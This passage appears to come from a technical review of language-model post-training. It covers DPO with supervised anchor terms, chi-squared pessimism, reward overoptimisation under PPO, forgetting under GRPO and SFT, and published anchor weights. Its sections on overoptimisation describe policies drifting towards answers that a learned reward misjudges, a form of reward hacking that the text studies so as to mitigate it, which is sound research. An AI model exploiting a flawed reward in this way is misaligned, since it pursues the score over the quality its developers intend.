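The difference is the set of reward functions. Suppose we add every weighted average of the two reward functions to $\mathcal{F}$. All of them still fit the data equally well, but the supervised term now differs between them. It is highest for the equal mixture, under which A and B are each worth 0.5. Any positive anchor weight then selects that mixture, and the resulting policy is the maximin policy in the table, which gives the safe answer 97 per cent of the time.

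The original maximin problem gives the same good result even with only two reward functions. It fixes the policy before choosing the worst reward function, so a policy that favours B is scored by the reward function under which B is worthless. After the swap, the reward function is chosen first and the policy can exploit it. Huang and colleagues' result is therefore an objection to replacing the maximin problem with the practical loss. They do not dispute Liu and colleagues' guarantee for the maximin problem.

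It is unclear how closely language models satisfy the convexity condition. Averaging two reward functions corresponds to taking the geometric mean of two policies' answer probabilities and rescaling it. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the result, and Huang and colleagues call the condition unrealistic. But their example has only two reward functions, while a network with billions of parameters can probably represent many compromises between two extremes. The example rules out a guarantee for all model classes, but it doesn't show how often such a tie occurs in real training.

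Convexity seems to matter less when a model can gather new preferences during training. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xie and colleagues that reverses the sign of the supervised term to encourage the model to try unfamiliar answers. Its guarantee covers general model classes without a convexity condition. Reversing the sign makes sense in this setting because labellers can correct a wrong guess about an unfamiliar answer, which they can't do with a fixed dataset.

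### A stronger penalty on rare answers

The example also shows why log-likelihood is a weak constraint on rare answers. Suppose training moves 60 per cent of a policy's probability to a single answer and scales down all the others in proportion. The table gives the resulting divergence from the reference policy by three measures. The first equals the supervised term, up to a constant, if that term's texts come from the reference policy. The second is the usual KL penalty.

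| Original probability of the answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 36 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.92 | 8.0 | 360,000 |

The forward KL divergence hardly depends on how rare the answer was, because it mainly measures how much probability other answers lose. The reverse KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. But the amount of evidence about an answer's reward is roughly proportional to how often the answer appears in the data, so a penalty that reflects uncertainty should grow much faster than either divergence as answers become rarer.

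The chi-squared divergence does so. Huang and colleagues define it as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

They prove that if a reward function has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on answers from the reference policy, its average error on answers from $\pi$ is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}}$. We can therefore use the divergence to judge how far to trust the reward function on the policy's own answers.

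Their method, $\chi$PO, changes one function in DPO. Let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the ratios of the chosen and rejected answers' current probabilities to their reference probabilities. DPO uses the logarithms of these ratios, while $\chi$PO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w)-\beta\,\phi(z_l)\big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and limits the size of the difference inside $\sigma$. This corresponds to penalising both the chi-squared and the KL divergence. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires, and the added $z$ supplies the pessimism.

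Under a KL penalty alone, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, compared with about $1+R/\beta$ under both penalties. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the four-answer example, $\chi$PO gives B less than 3 per cent of the probability even though it learned the wrong reward function. The developer can also use a much smaller $\beta$ without making rare answers likely, which avoids the slow $1/\log n$ rate.

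The guarantee for $\chi$PO does not need convexity. With the best choice of $\beta$, the shortfall against any policy $\pi$ is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. This assumes that they include the best policy under the combined penalty and that the rewards they imply are bounded. The best $\beta$ depends on $C_\pi$, which a developer doesn't usually know. Setting $\beta$ without that knowledge replaces $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ with $C_\pi$.

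Neither guarantee extends to every kind of human preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preferences cannot run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form, no method that learns from a fixed dataset can guarantee good results when the dataset covers only a single good policy. This holds even if the learner knows that the correct preference model is one of two candidates.

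They tested $\chi$PO on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to a baseline's, averaged over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO, per cent | DPO, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
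| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

$\chi$PO was much less sensitive to long training and a small $\beta$. But the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO than in DPO, so the rows do not compare equally constrained models. At each method's best setting, the difference is within the noise. Huang and colleagues did not test DPO with a supervised term, so this experiment can't show whether the theoretical weakness of that term matters in practice.

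### Experimental evidence for pessimism

Liu and colleagues tested their method by repeating the training of two public chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, which had originally used DPO. They added a supervised term on the chosen answers, with $\eta=0.005$, and kept the other DPO settings the same.

| | Beta: DPO | Beta: with term | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: with term |
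|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to DPO by GPT-4, per cent | – | 56.0 | – | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench score, 1 to 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, per cent | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw, per cent | 17.3 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 |

Every difference favours the supervised term, but most are small. The direct comparisons with DPO used only 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so neither result is clearly better than chance. The largest gain, 3.7 points in Beta's raw AlpacaEval score, is a little under two standard errors, and Gemma hardly improved on AlpacaEval.

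The chosen answers also kept a higher log-probability than under DPO, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence of less overoptimisation. In their theory, an overrated bad answer takes probability away from good ones, so a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability can be a symptom of overoptimisation. But the supervised term trains the model to raise that log-probability directly, whether or not the model overrates any unseen answers. The log-probability can also fall without any error in the reward, because answers share the model's parameters. A stronger test would measure whether the supervised term delays the decline in the quality of the model's own answers as the model moves further from the reference policy.

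Their theory also extends to new prompts, provided that none is much more common in use than in training. To check this condition for the two benchmarks, Liu and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the prompts' embeddings, vectors of 1,536 numbers that represent their content. The benchmark prompts overlapped with the training data in the plot, but two dimensions can hide differences between the full embeddings.

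Better evidence for the premise behind pessimism comes from reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined where a learned reward goes wrong. They trained a second output of the reward model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They called an answer unsupported if this output gave almost no probability to at least one token in the answer.

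In three PPO runs, the reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model on 72 to 76 per cent of comparisons involving supported answers, about as often as on its test set. For unsupported answers, agreement was 58 to 62 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on. This matches the assumption that policies drift towards answers on which the reward is unreliable.

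Dai and colleagues' behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) applies pessimism to individual tokens. It trains PPO's value model to give a very low constant value to tokens that the reward model's training data don't support, and to treat the rest as usual. A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the reference policy, whereas BSPO lets the policy move freely as long as it uses supported tokens.

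The experiments compared BSPO with plain PPO and with PPO trained on the lowest score from several reward models, a simple way to make the reward estimate pessimistic. GPT-4o judged each policy's answers against those of the starting model.

| Win rate against the starting model, per cent | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| PPO with the lowest of several rewards | 53.2 | 51.8 |
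| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The learned reward kept rising for all three methods, so PPO's decline is a case of overoptimisation. Both pessimistic methods stayed ahead of the starting model, but only BSPO continued to improve. Neither uses a supervised term, so these results are evidence for pessimism in general, but not for the supervised term as a way of achieving it.

Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with DPO and with Liu and colleagues' version of DPO. Both DPO methods improved on the base model, but less than BSPO did. The gap may not be due to a difference in pessimism, because BSPO also learns from new answers that the model generates during training, while the other two learn only from a fixed set of preference pairs.

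## Does reinforcement learning on a model's own samples still need an anchor?

Many recent reasoning models learn from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is correct. Several studies found that this kind of reinforcement learning causes very little forgetting even without an anchor or a KL penalty, which leaves little for an anchor to fix. But most of the experiments were short and used a single task, and a model can still start failing problems that it solved earlier in the same run.

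### Less drift, less forgetting

*RL's Razor* compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Both methods trained an instruction-following Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the same prompts. For SFT, the researchers used correct solutions from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO used only a reward based on whether each answer was correct, with no KL penalty.

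The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and a programming test. As GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on these tests hardly changed. SFT models lost earlier abilities as they improved, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with considerable forgetting. A 7-billion-parameter robot model showed the same contrast. Larger language models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, had the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the chemistry questions.

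The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, measured only on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A quadratic curve in the trained model's divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, where the researchers could run hundreds of experiments, it explained 96 per cent, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. An anchor made of the starting model's own answers to the new prompts would reduce this divergence directly, but reinforcement learning seems to keep it small without an anchor.

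Suppose, for example, a model answers a question with A 30 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 60 per cent, and both A and B are correct. Any mixture of A and B is perfectly accurate. The mixture closest to the starting model keeps the original proportions, 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B, and its reverse KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92. Training the model to match a teacher who always writes B gives the same accuracy but a divergence of 2.30. If training instead samples answers from the model and reinforces the correct ones, A will appear three times as often as B, so the proportions come from the model.

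*RL's Razor* proves that, with a right-or-wrong reward, policy gradients converge to the closest accurate policy. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted samples almost exactly and that the possible policies form an exponential family, which is not generally true of neural networks. Even in the example, ordinary gradient steps don't lead to that policy. If training adjusts the logits of the three answers directly, the logit of each correct answer rises in proportion to its current probability, so A's advantage over B grows. By the time the model is 95 per cent accurate, A is about 11 times as likely as B, instead of 3 times.

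This change has little effect on the KL divergence, which is 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the closest policy of the same accuracy. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore stay near the starting model and still lose much of its variety. This happened in Li and colleagues' experiment with database queries, where an anchor restored about half of the lost variety.

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might affect forgetting: it trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of incorrect ones. To separate these effects, the researchers tried two more methods on the chemistry task. The first sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, which caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. The second contrasted correct and incorrect answers from a fixed dataset, and its forgetting was similar to SFT's. The source of the answers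 therefore mattered more than whether training penalised incorrect ones.

Whether a supervised term preserves or erases abilities depends on how far its text is from what the model would already write. In the image classifier, the researchers could calculate the accurate set of labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

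### Fresh answers from the current model

*Retaining by Doing* repeated the comparison with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were following instructions, general knowledge, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a total. After training a model on one task, the researchers tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two safety datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers for SFT. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two largest models; a negative loss is a gain.

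| Model and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
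| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT gained more than GRPO on instructions, but GRPO's average loss elsewhere never exceeded 3.4 points. An anchor could therefore have recovered at most 3.4 points on average, although the loss on any one test could have been larger.

The effect on conversation was larger. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 per cent to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0 per cent after GRPO. The zero suggests that the model had stopped writing normal replies, which may be a change in how it responds more than a loss of knowledge.

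These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Removing it made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less than GRPO in most cases but also forgot little. The researchers attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data, as *RL's Razor* does.

A model's own answers stop being on-policy as training changes the model. The researchers tested this with "Self-SFT", which samples up to five correct answers per prompt from the starting model and trains on them for two epochs. The argument in *RL's Razor* implies that this should do little damage, because the answers come from the accurate distribution closest to the starting model. But the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 points after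 training on the larger model's answers.

The likely reason is that training never reached the distribution the answers came from. A few samples represent that distribution poorly, and repeated training on them at a high learning rate pulls the model towards those particular texts. The measured divergence from the starting model was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch largely solved the problem. This approach reached about the same accuracy as SFT with mild or no forgetting, and it needs less generation than sampling at every step.

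The two studies disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between them across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. After training on general knowledge, the small Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 with Self-SFT but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. The small Llama model had a divergence of 4.1 with GRPO and lost 0.3 points.

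Part of the disagreement probably comes from pooling results across tasks. Divergences on Countdown exceeded 1,000, while those on general knowledge stayed below 50, so a single line through all the results will fit badly. The main experiments in *RL's Razor* used only one language model. A developer could reasonably use the divergence to compare runs of the same model on the same task, but there is no universal safe threshold.

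*Retaining by Doing* also includes a simulation with bell curves, in which one part of the model represents old knowledge and another has to move to a new target. When the target was near, reinforcement learning moved the second part and left the first almost intact, but it began to disturb the first part as the distance grew. On-policy training should therefore protect a model less when the new task is very different from what it can already do.

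### How correct demonstrations can cause errors

A drift in wording can lead to wrong answers, even though a paraphrase of a correct answer is still correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show how in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, using a simple classifier as their model. The correct answer to each prompt is one of two options, such as yes or no, and the model can express each option with any of $M$ tokens. It scores every token and outputs the one with the highest score.

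Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 45 per cent, and "No" and "Nope" 27.5 per cent each. If it outputs its most likely response, it will answer "Yes", even though the two negative responses have a combined probability of 55 per cent. A teacher can create this imbalance without ever giving a wrong answer, by always wording a positive answer as "Yes" but varying between "No" and "Nope" for a negative one.

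The imbalance spreads to old tasks because they share the model's weights. Liang and colleagues split each token's weights into the average for its answer and a remainder, $\beta_a$, which encodes the preference for that wording. Starting from no preference, one average step of SFT changes the part of $\beta_a$ that is irrelevant to the correct answer by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho(a)-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\mu$$

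Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher chooses token $a$ when its answer is correct, and $\mu$ is the average prompt of the new task. The change is zero if the teacher uses all wordings equally often. Otherwise the model comes to favour the teacher's wording on any prompt that has something in common with $\mu$, including prompts from the old task.

Reinforcement learning rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them never develops one. Liang and colleagues compare SFT and reinforcement learning when both start from a model that makes no errors on the old task. They prove that SFT causes errors on both tasks over an initial period of training, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof assumes that the new task's average prompt is not zero and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for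 the other.

Real models start with many preferences, and the example with answers A and B shows that reinforcement learning can amplify them. The errors also depend on the model always outputting its most likely token, and sampling would probably make them rarer. The proof therefore establishes a possible cause of forgetting but does not show how much of the forgetting in language models it explains.

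An anchor is also a supervised loss, so the same mechanism can affect it. Documents from the model's own pretraining corpus contain few habits that it hasn't already learned, but text from elsewhere may contain many. This could be one reason Llama forgot more when Marek and colleagues trained it on another model's corpus with the ordinary next-token loss.

### Why InstructGPT forgot anyway

PPO also trains on the model's own answers, yet it lowered the largest InstructGPT model's SQuAD score by nearly 18 points when the prompt included examples, so on-policy data alone can't be enough to prevent forgetting.

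With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy has nothing more to gain on a prompt once all its answers are correct. If its initial success rate is $p$, a perfectly accurate policy exists at a reverse KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the initial policy, which is 0.92 nats for a success rate of 40 per cent and 4.6 for 1 per cent. A learned reward gives almost every pair of answers different scores, so the policy can keep gaining by shifting towards higher-scoring answers. If it settles on one 100-token answer, each of whose tokens originally had a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 69 nats. InstructGPT's KL penalty discouraged such large divergences, but its coefficient was small.

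The studies also started from different kinds of models. OpenAI measured performance losses relative to the original GPT-3, which had never been trained to follow instructions. The models in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* had already been trained to do so, and any losses from that training were part of their baseline. Both papers also used rewards for verifiably correct answers, so neither tests whether on-policy training protects a model that learns from human preferences, which is the case OpenAI developed PPO-ptx for.

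### Problems solved and then lost

Average scores can hide forgetting within the training task itself. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems that combine images and text, using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Accuracy on validation problems levelled off after roughly 100 steps, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, so new failures increasingly cancelled out new successes.

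GRPO does nothing to protect a problem that the model has mastered. For each of $K$ answers to a problem, it computes the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

If all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes no gradient. Only problems with mixed results change the model, and those changes can worsen its answers to problems it had mastered. A small decline is also easy to miss, because if the success rate on a problem falls to 90 per cent, eight sampled answers will still all be correct 43 per cent of the time.

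Their remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of some of the problems the model has mastered. Every fifth step, it replaces a tenth of the batch with problems from the queue, and the model answers them again. Problems that the model still solves every time leave the queue, while those with any wrong answers go to the back for another review. In about 21 per cent of reviews, the model gave both right and wrong answers, which gave GRPO a training signal from those problems again.

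Qin and colleagues then sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems. On 292 "fragile" problems, the starting model had succeeded at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. After GRPO, the model failed every attempt on 11.0 per cent of these fragile problems, compared with 6.8 per cent with ReMind. Across all 700 problems, the model did worse than at the start on 13.0 per cent after GRPO and 10.0 per cent with ReMind.

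These figures somewhat overstate forgetting. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 64 has a 37 per cent chance of producing no correct answer in 64 attempts, even if the model hasn't changed. This sampling noise affects both methods, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But that difference is only 12 problems (32 against 20), a little under two standard errors if we treat the results as independent.

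The benchmark results are stronger. The table gives averages over eight tests of reasoning about images and text.

| Method | What it adds to GRPO | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 60.25 |
| MCPO | A limit on drift for mastered problems, and more weight on mostly solved ones | 61.30 |
| RePO | Reuse of answers sampled earlier in training | 62.02 |
| Random review | Fresh answers to any problem seen before | 62.92 |
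| ReMind | Fresh answers to mastered problems, with repeats after errors | 64.06 |

Three further runs of ReMind averaged 64.18 and differed by less than 0.1 point, though Qin and colleagues report only one GRPO run. Random review provided 70 per cent of ReMind's gain, so much of the benefit came from returning to old problems. When review took up 10 per cent of training instead of 2, the average fell to 62.83, possibly because review displaced new problems.

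ReMind serves the same purpose as an anchor but uses no fixed text. The model can solve an old problem in a new way because the reward depends only on the result. Fresh answers worked better here than reused ones, which is consistent with the evidence for on-policy data. However, ReMind can review only problems that are in the training set and have a checkable answer, so it does not directly protect translation, truthfulness or ordinary conversation.

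### Longer runs

Retaining earlier abilities may matter more as training continues. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models as agents for tasks such as customer service and web browsing. The same model chose an action, predicted what would follow, criticised the action in words and then proposed a better one. Only choosing and criticising actions were trained directly. The model did the predicting and proposing through prompting alone.

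As training went on, the model became worse at following those prompts, and in every run its score collapsed to zero. The researchers then added two KL penalties that kept the model close to its original behaviour in the roles that were not directly trained. The penalties prevented the collapse and allowed longer runs, but the extra training improved final performance only slightly. The researchers left the penalties out of their standard method and stopped each run before the collapse.

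This is only indirect evidence about on-policy reinforcement learning, because the method trains on stored experience and imitates its own improved actions with a supervised loss. The paper also gives no scores for the runs with the penalties. Still, it shows that protection against forgetting may be unnecessary if a model reaches its best performance before it loses anything important, because a developer can stop training at that point. This doesn't work if training has to continue so that the model can learn further tasks.

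Large developers are more likely to be in that position. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K2 on many kinds of tasks, and the small experiments do not show that its anchor was unnecessary. *RL's Razor* notes that the link between KL divergence and forgetting is untested at the scale of the largest models, and *Retaining by Doing* tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, trained on one task for at most two epochs.

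### Demonstrations used to teach

Some methods add a supervised loss to reinforcement learning to teach a model new abilities rather than preserve old ones. The formula may be the same as an anchor's, but the text consists of expert solutions to new problems. In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply such a loss only when all eight of the model's attempts at a task fail. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. The expert solutions provide a training signal in the first case, and ReMind's reviews provide one in the second. The weight on the expert solutions falls steadily to zero, as with demonstrations in DAPG, so that the model can eventually surpass the expert. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned household tasks and then trained on online shopping. Its success rate on household tasks went from 74.4 per cent to 69.3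 with SFT, 74.2 with GRPO, 70.3 with SFT followed by GRPO, and 75.5 with TSRL. On shopping, TSRL reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 70.0 for GRPO. The model had again forgotten almost nothing with GRPO alone, so the expert solutions mainly helped it learn the new task. To preserve an old ability, a developer would have to choose text that exercises it and keep the weight above zero throughout training.

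## How are the anchor data and its weight chosen in practice?

Published anchor weights range from 0.00001 to 27.8, the value used in InstructGPT. Much of that range arises because some teams sum the log-likelihood over an answer while others average it over the tokens. A weight's effect also depends on how strongly the preference objective acts on the same answer. A developer who copies a weight without checking both details can easily make the anchor a hundred times too strong or too weak.

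### Converting a weight into a pull

We can compare weights by the size of each term's gradient with respect to the log-probability of the chosen answer. For DPO at a margin of $m$, this size is $\beta\sigma(-m)$, so it starts at $\beta/2$, the same factor that appears in the initial gradient in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026). For a supervised term with weight $\alpha$, it stays at $\alpha/n_w$ if the trainer averages over the answer's $n_w$ tokens, or at $\alpha$ if the trainer sums over them.

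The table gives the pulls on a chosen answer of 200 tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| Margin | DPO | Supervised term, averaged | Supervised term, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.00025 | 0.005 | 1 |

At the start, the summed term is 20 times as strong as DPO and the averaged term a tenth as strong. The averaged term overtakes DPO at a margin of

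$$m^* = \log\Big(\frac{\beta\,n_w}{\alpha} - 1\Big)$$

which is 2.9 in this example. By a margin of 4, it is nearly three times stronger. Reaching that margin takes a change of 40 in the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, or 0.2 per token if both have 200 tokens. The anchor can therefore take over well before training ends. DPO's push against the rejected answer fades at the same rate, so late training increasingly resembles SFT on the chosen answers.

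DPO can use either summed or averaged log-probabilities. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese models, describes DPO with summed log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.5$. One experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains an OLMo 2 model with averaged log-probabilities and $\beta = 5$. Yuan also averaged them in the experiment with company filings, but set $\beta$ to 0.5. The last column below shows how strong an averaged supervised term with a weight of 1 would be in each setting.

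| Setting | $\beta$ | Log-probabilities in DPO | DPO's initial pull, 200 tokens | Supervised term relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.1 | Summed | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.5 | Summed | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 experiment | 5 | Averaged | 0.0125 | 0.4 |
| Company filings | 0.5 | Averaged | 0.00125 | 4 |

The same weight is 200 times stronger, relative to DPO, in the last row than in the second. When both terms use averages, the answer's length cancels, and the supervised term's upward push on the chosen answer is $\alpha/(\beta\sigma(-m))$ times DPO's, where $m$ is the margin. Yuan set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5, so this ratio was $1+e^m$. It was 2 at the start, 3.7 at a margin of 1, 21 at a margin of 3 and about 1,100 at the final margin of 7. Most of the 30-point loss in routing happened between margins of 1 and 3, when the supervised term was already supplying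 most of the upward push. A larger weight on the same text therefore probably would not have prevented the loss.

Yuan and colleagues, who tested weights from 0.01 to 0.5 in chat, print a supervised loss summed over tokens, but they almost certainly averaged it. At a weight of 0.5, the weighted loss was about equal to the initial DPO loss, which is always $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the unweighted loss must have been about 1.4. That is a normal value per token, but as the sum over a 200-token reply it would mean that the model gave the average token an implausibly high probability of 99.3 per cent.

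In PPO, doubling every reward halves the relative strength of a given $\gamma$, unless the trainer rescales the advantages to a standard size. A $\gamma$ from another team's report is therefore at best a starting point for a new search.

### Published recipes

Meta added a supervised term to the DPO stage of Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the term stabilised training by preserving the desired formatting and preventing the log-probability of chosen answers from falling. NVIDIA used such a term in two successive stages for a 340-billion-parameter model (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). A later NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), includes one in a side experiment. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that critiques and judges other models' answers.

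| Model | Main objective | Anchor text | Anchor weight | Sum or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Chosen answers | 0.2 | Probably average |
| Nemotron-4 340B, DPO stage | DPO, $\beta$ from 0.0003 to 0.003 | Chosen answers, filtered with a reward model | 0.00001 to 0.001 | Probably sum |
| Nemotron-4 340B, later stage | Matching the reward gap, $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1 | Chosen answers, filtered less strictly | 0.00001 | Probably sum |
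| InternLM2 | PPO | Pretraining text | 0.5 | Unclear |
| Selene Mini | DPO | Chosen critiques and judgements | 1 | Probably average |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, side experiment | DPO | The model's own chosen solutions | 0.2 | Unclear |

Moonshot AI also used an anchor for Kimi K2 but did not publish its weight.

Llama 3's anchor term follows the one Pang and colleagues used, which divides by answer length. If Llama 3 also divides by length, its term began 2 per cent as strong as DPO on a 200-token answer and would overtake DPO at a margin of 4.6. If Meta summed over tokens instead, the term would have been four times as strong as DPO from the start.

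Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO would both raise and lower their probability. If the supervised term still included them, it was the only part of the loss that directly trained the model to end its answers. This would explain why Meta gives formatting as one of its reasons for the term.

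Nemotron-4's weights were much smaller than Llama 3's, but its $\beta$ was also very small. With a weight of 0.0001 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, both within the ranges for the DPO stage, a summed term has a fifth of DPO's initial pull on the chosen answer. Relative to DPO's pull, that is ten times as strong as Llama 3's term, although the weight is 2,000 times smaller. An averaged term would have only a thousandth of DPO's pull and would hardly affect training, so NVIDIA probably used the sum.

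The later stage used a preference loss that NVIDIA calls RPO, which is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' method of the same name. It trains the margin to match the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. Differentiating the loss gives a pull on the chosen answer of

$$\beta\big[\sigma(\text{reward gap}) - \sigma(m)\big]$$

For a reward gap of 2, this starts at $0.38\beta$, reaches zero when the margin is 2 and reverses at larger margins. A loss with a stopping point should be less likely to keep pushing rejected answers down, so it may need less anchoring. This could be why NVIDIA chose a weight at the bottom of the earlier range, though the smaller weight also suits the looser filter, because there is less benefit in training the model to imitate lower-quality answers.

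NVIDIA published scores after every stage. DPO changed none of the five percentage scores by more than a point, while the first round of the later method raised strict accuracy at following instructions from 61.7 to 78.2 per cent. Both stages included a supervised term, so these scores do not show what the term contributed. The reports on Llama 3 and both Nemotron models do not compare otherwise identical runs with and without the term.

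In the Nemotron 3 Nano experiment, NVIDIA wanted to stop a model from calling tools it did not have. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems, and the developers marked correct solutions without invented tool calls as preferred. After 50 training steps of 128 pairs each, the share of GPQA science questions on which the model called a non-existent tool fell from 8.33 to 0.7 per cent, and accuracy rose from 65.15 to 69.19 per cent. The developers included the supervised loss "to stabilize outputs". They left DPO out of the released model's training because reinforcement learning achieved comparable results.

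They also list a "KL loss coefficient" of 0.05. Standard DPO has no separate KL term, so this is probably $\beta$. If it is, a supervised term averaged over a 10,000-token solution would initially be less than a thousandth as strong as DPO, while a summed term would be eight times as strong. The choice between summing and averaging matters more for models that give longer answers.

Atla tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for Selene Mini and chose 1. It didn't test higher weights, which might have worked better. *Efficient Long CoT Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) gives scores for several weights. The table shows the runs with 5,000 preference pairs.

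| Weight | Llama: MATH, per cent | Llama: AIME, per cent | Qwen: MATH, per cent | Qwen: AIME, per cent | Qwen: tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.40 | 15.65 | 54.80 | 18.22 | 627 |
| 0.2 | 46.20 | 14.79 | 58.00 | 18.11 | 1,078 |
| 0.3 | 52.40 | 17.90 | 55.60 | 19.94 | 1,353 |

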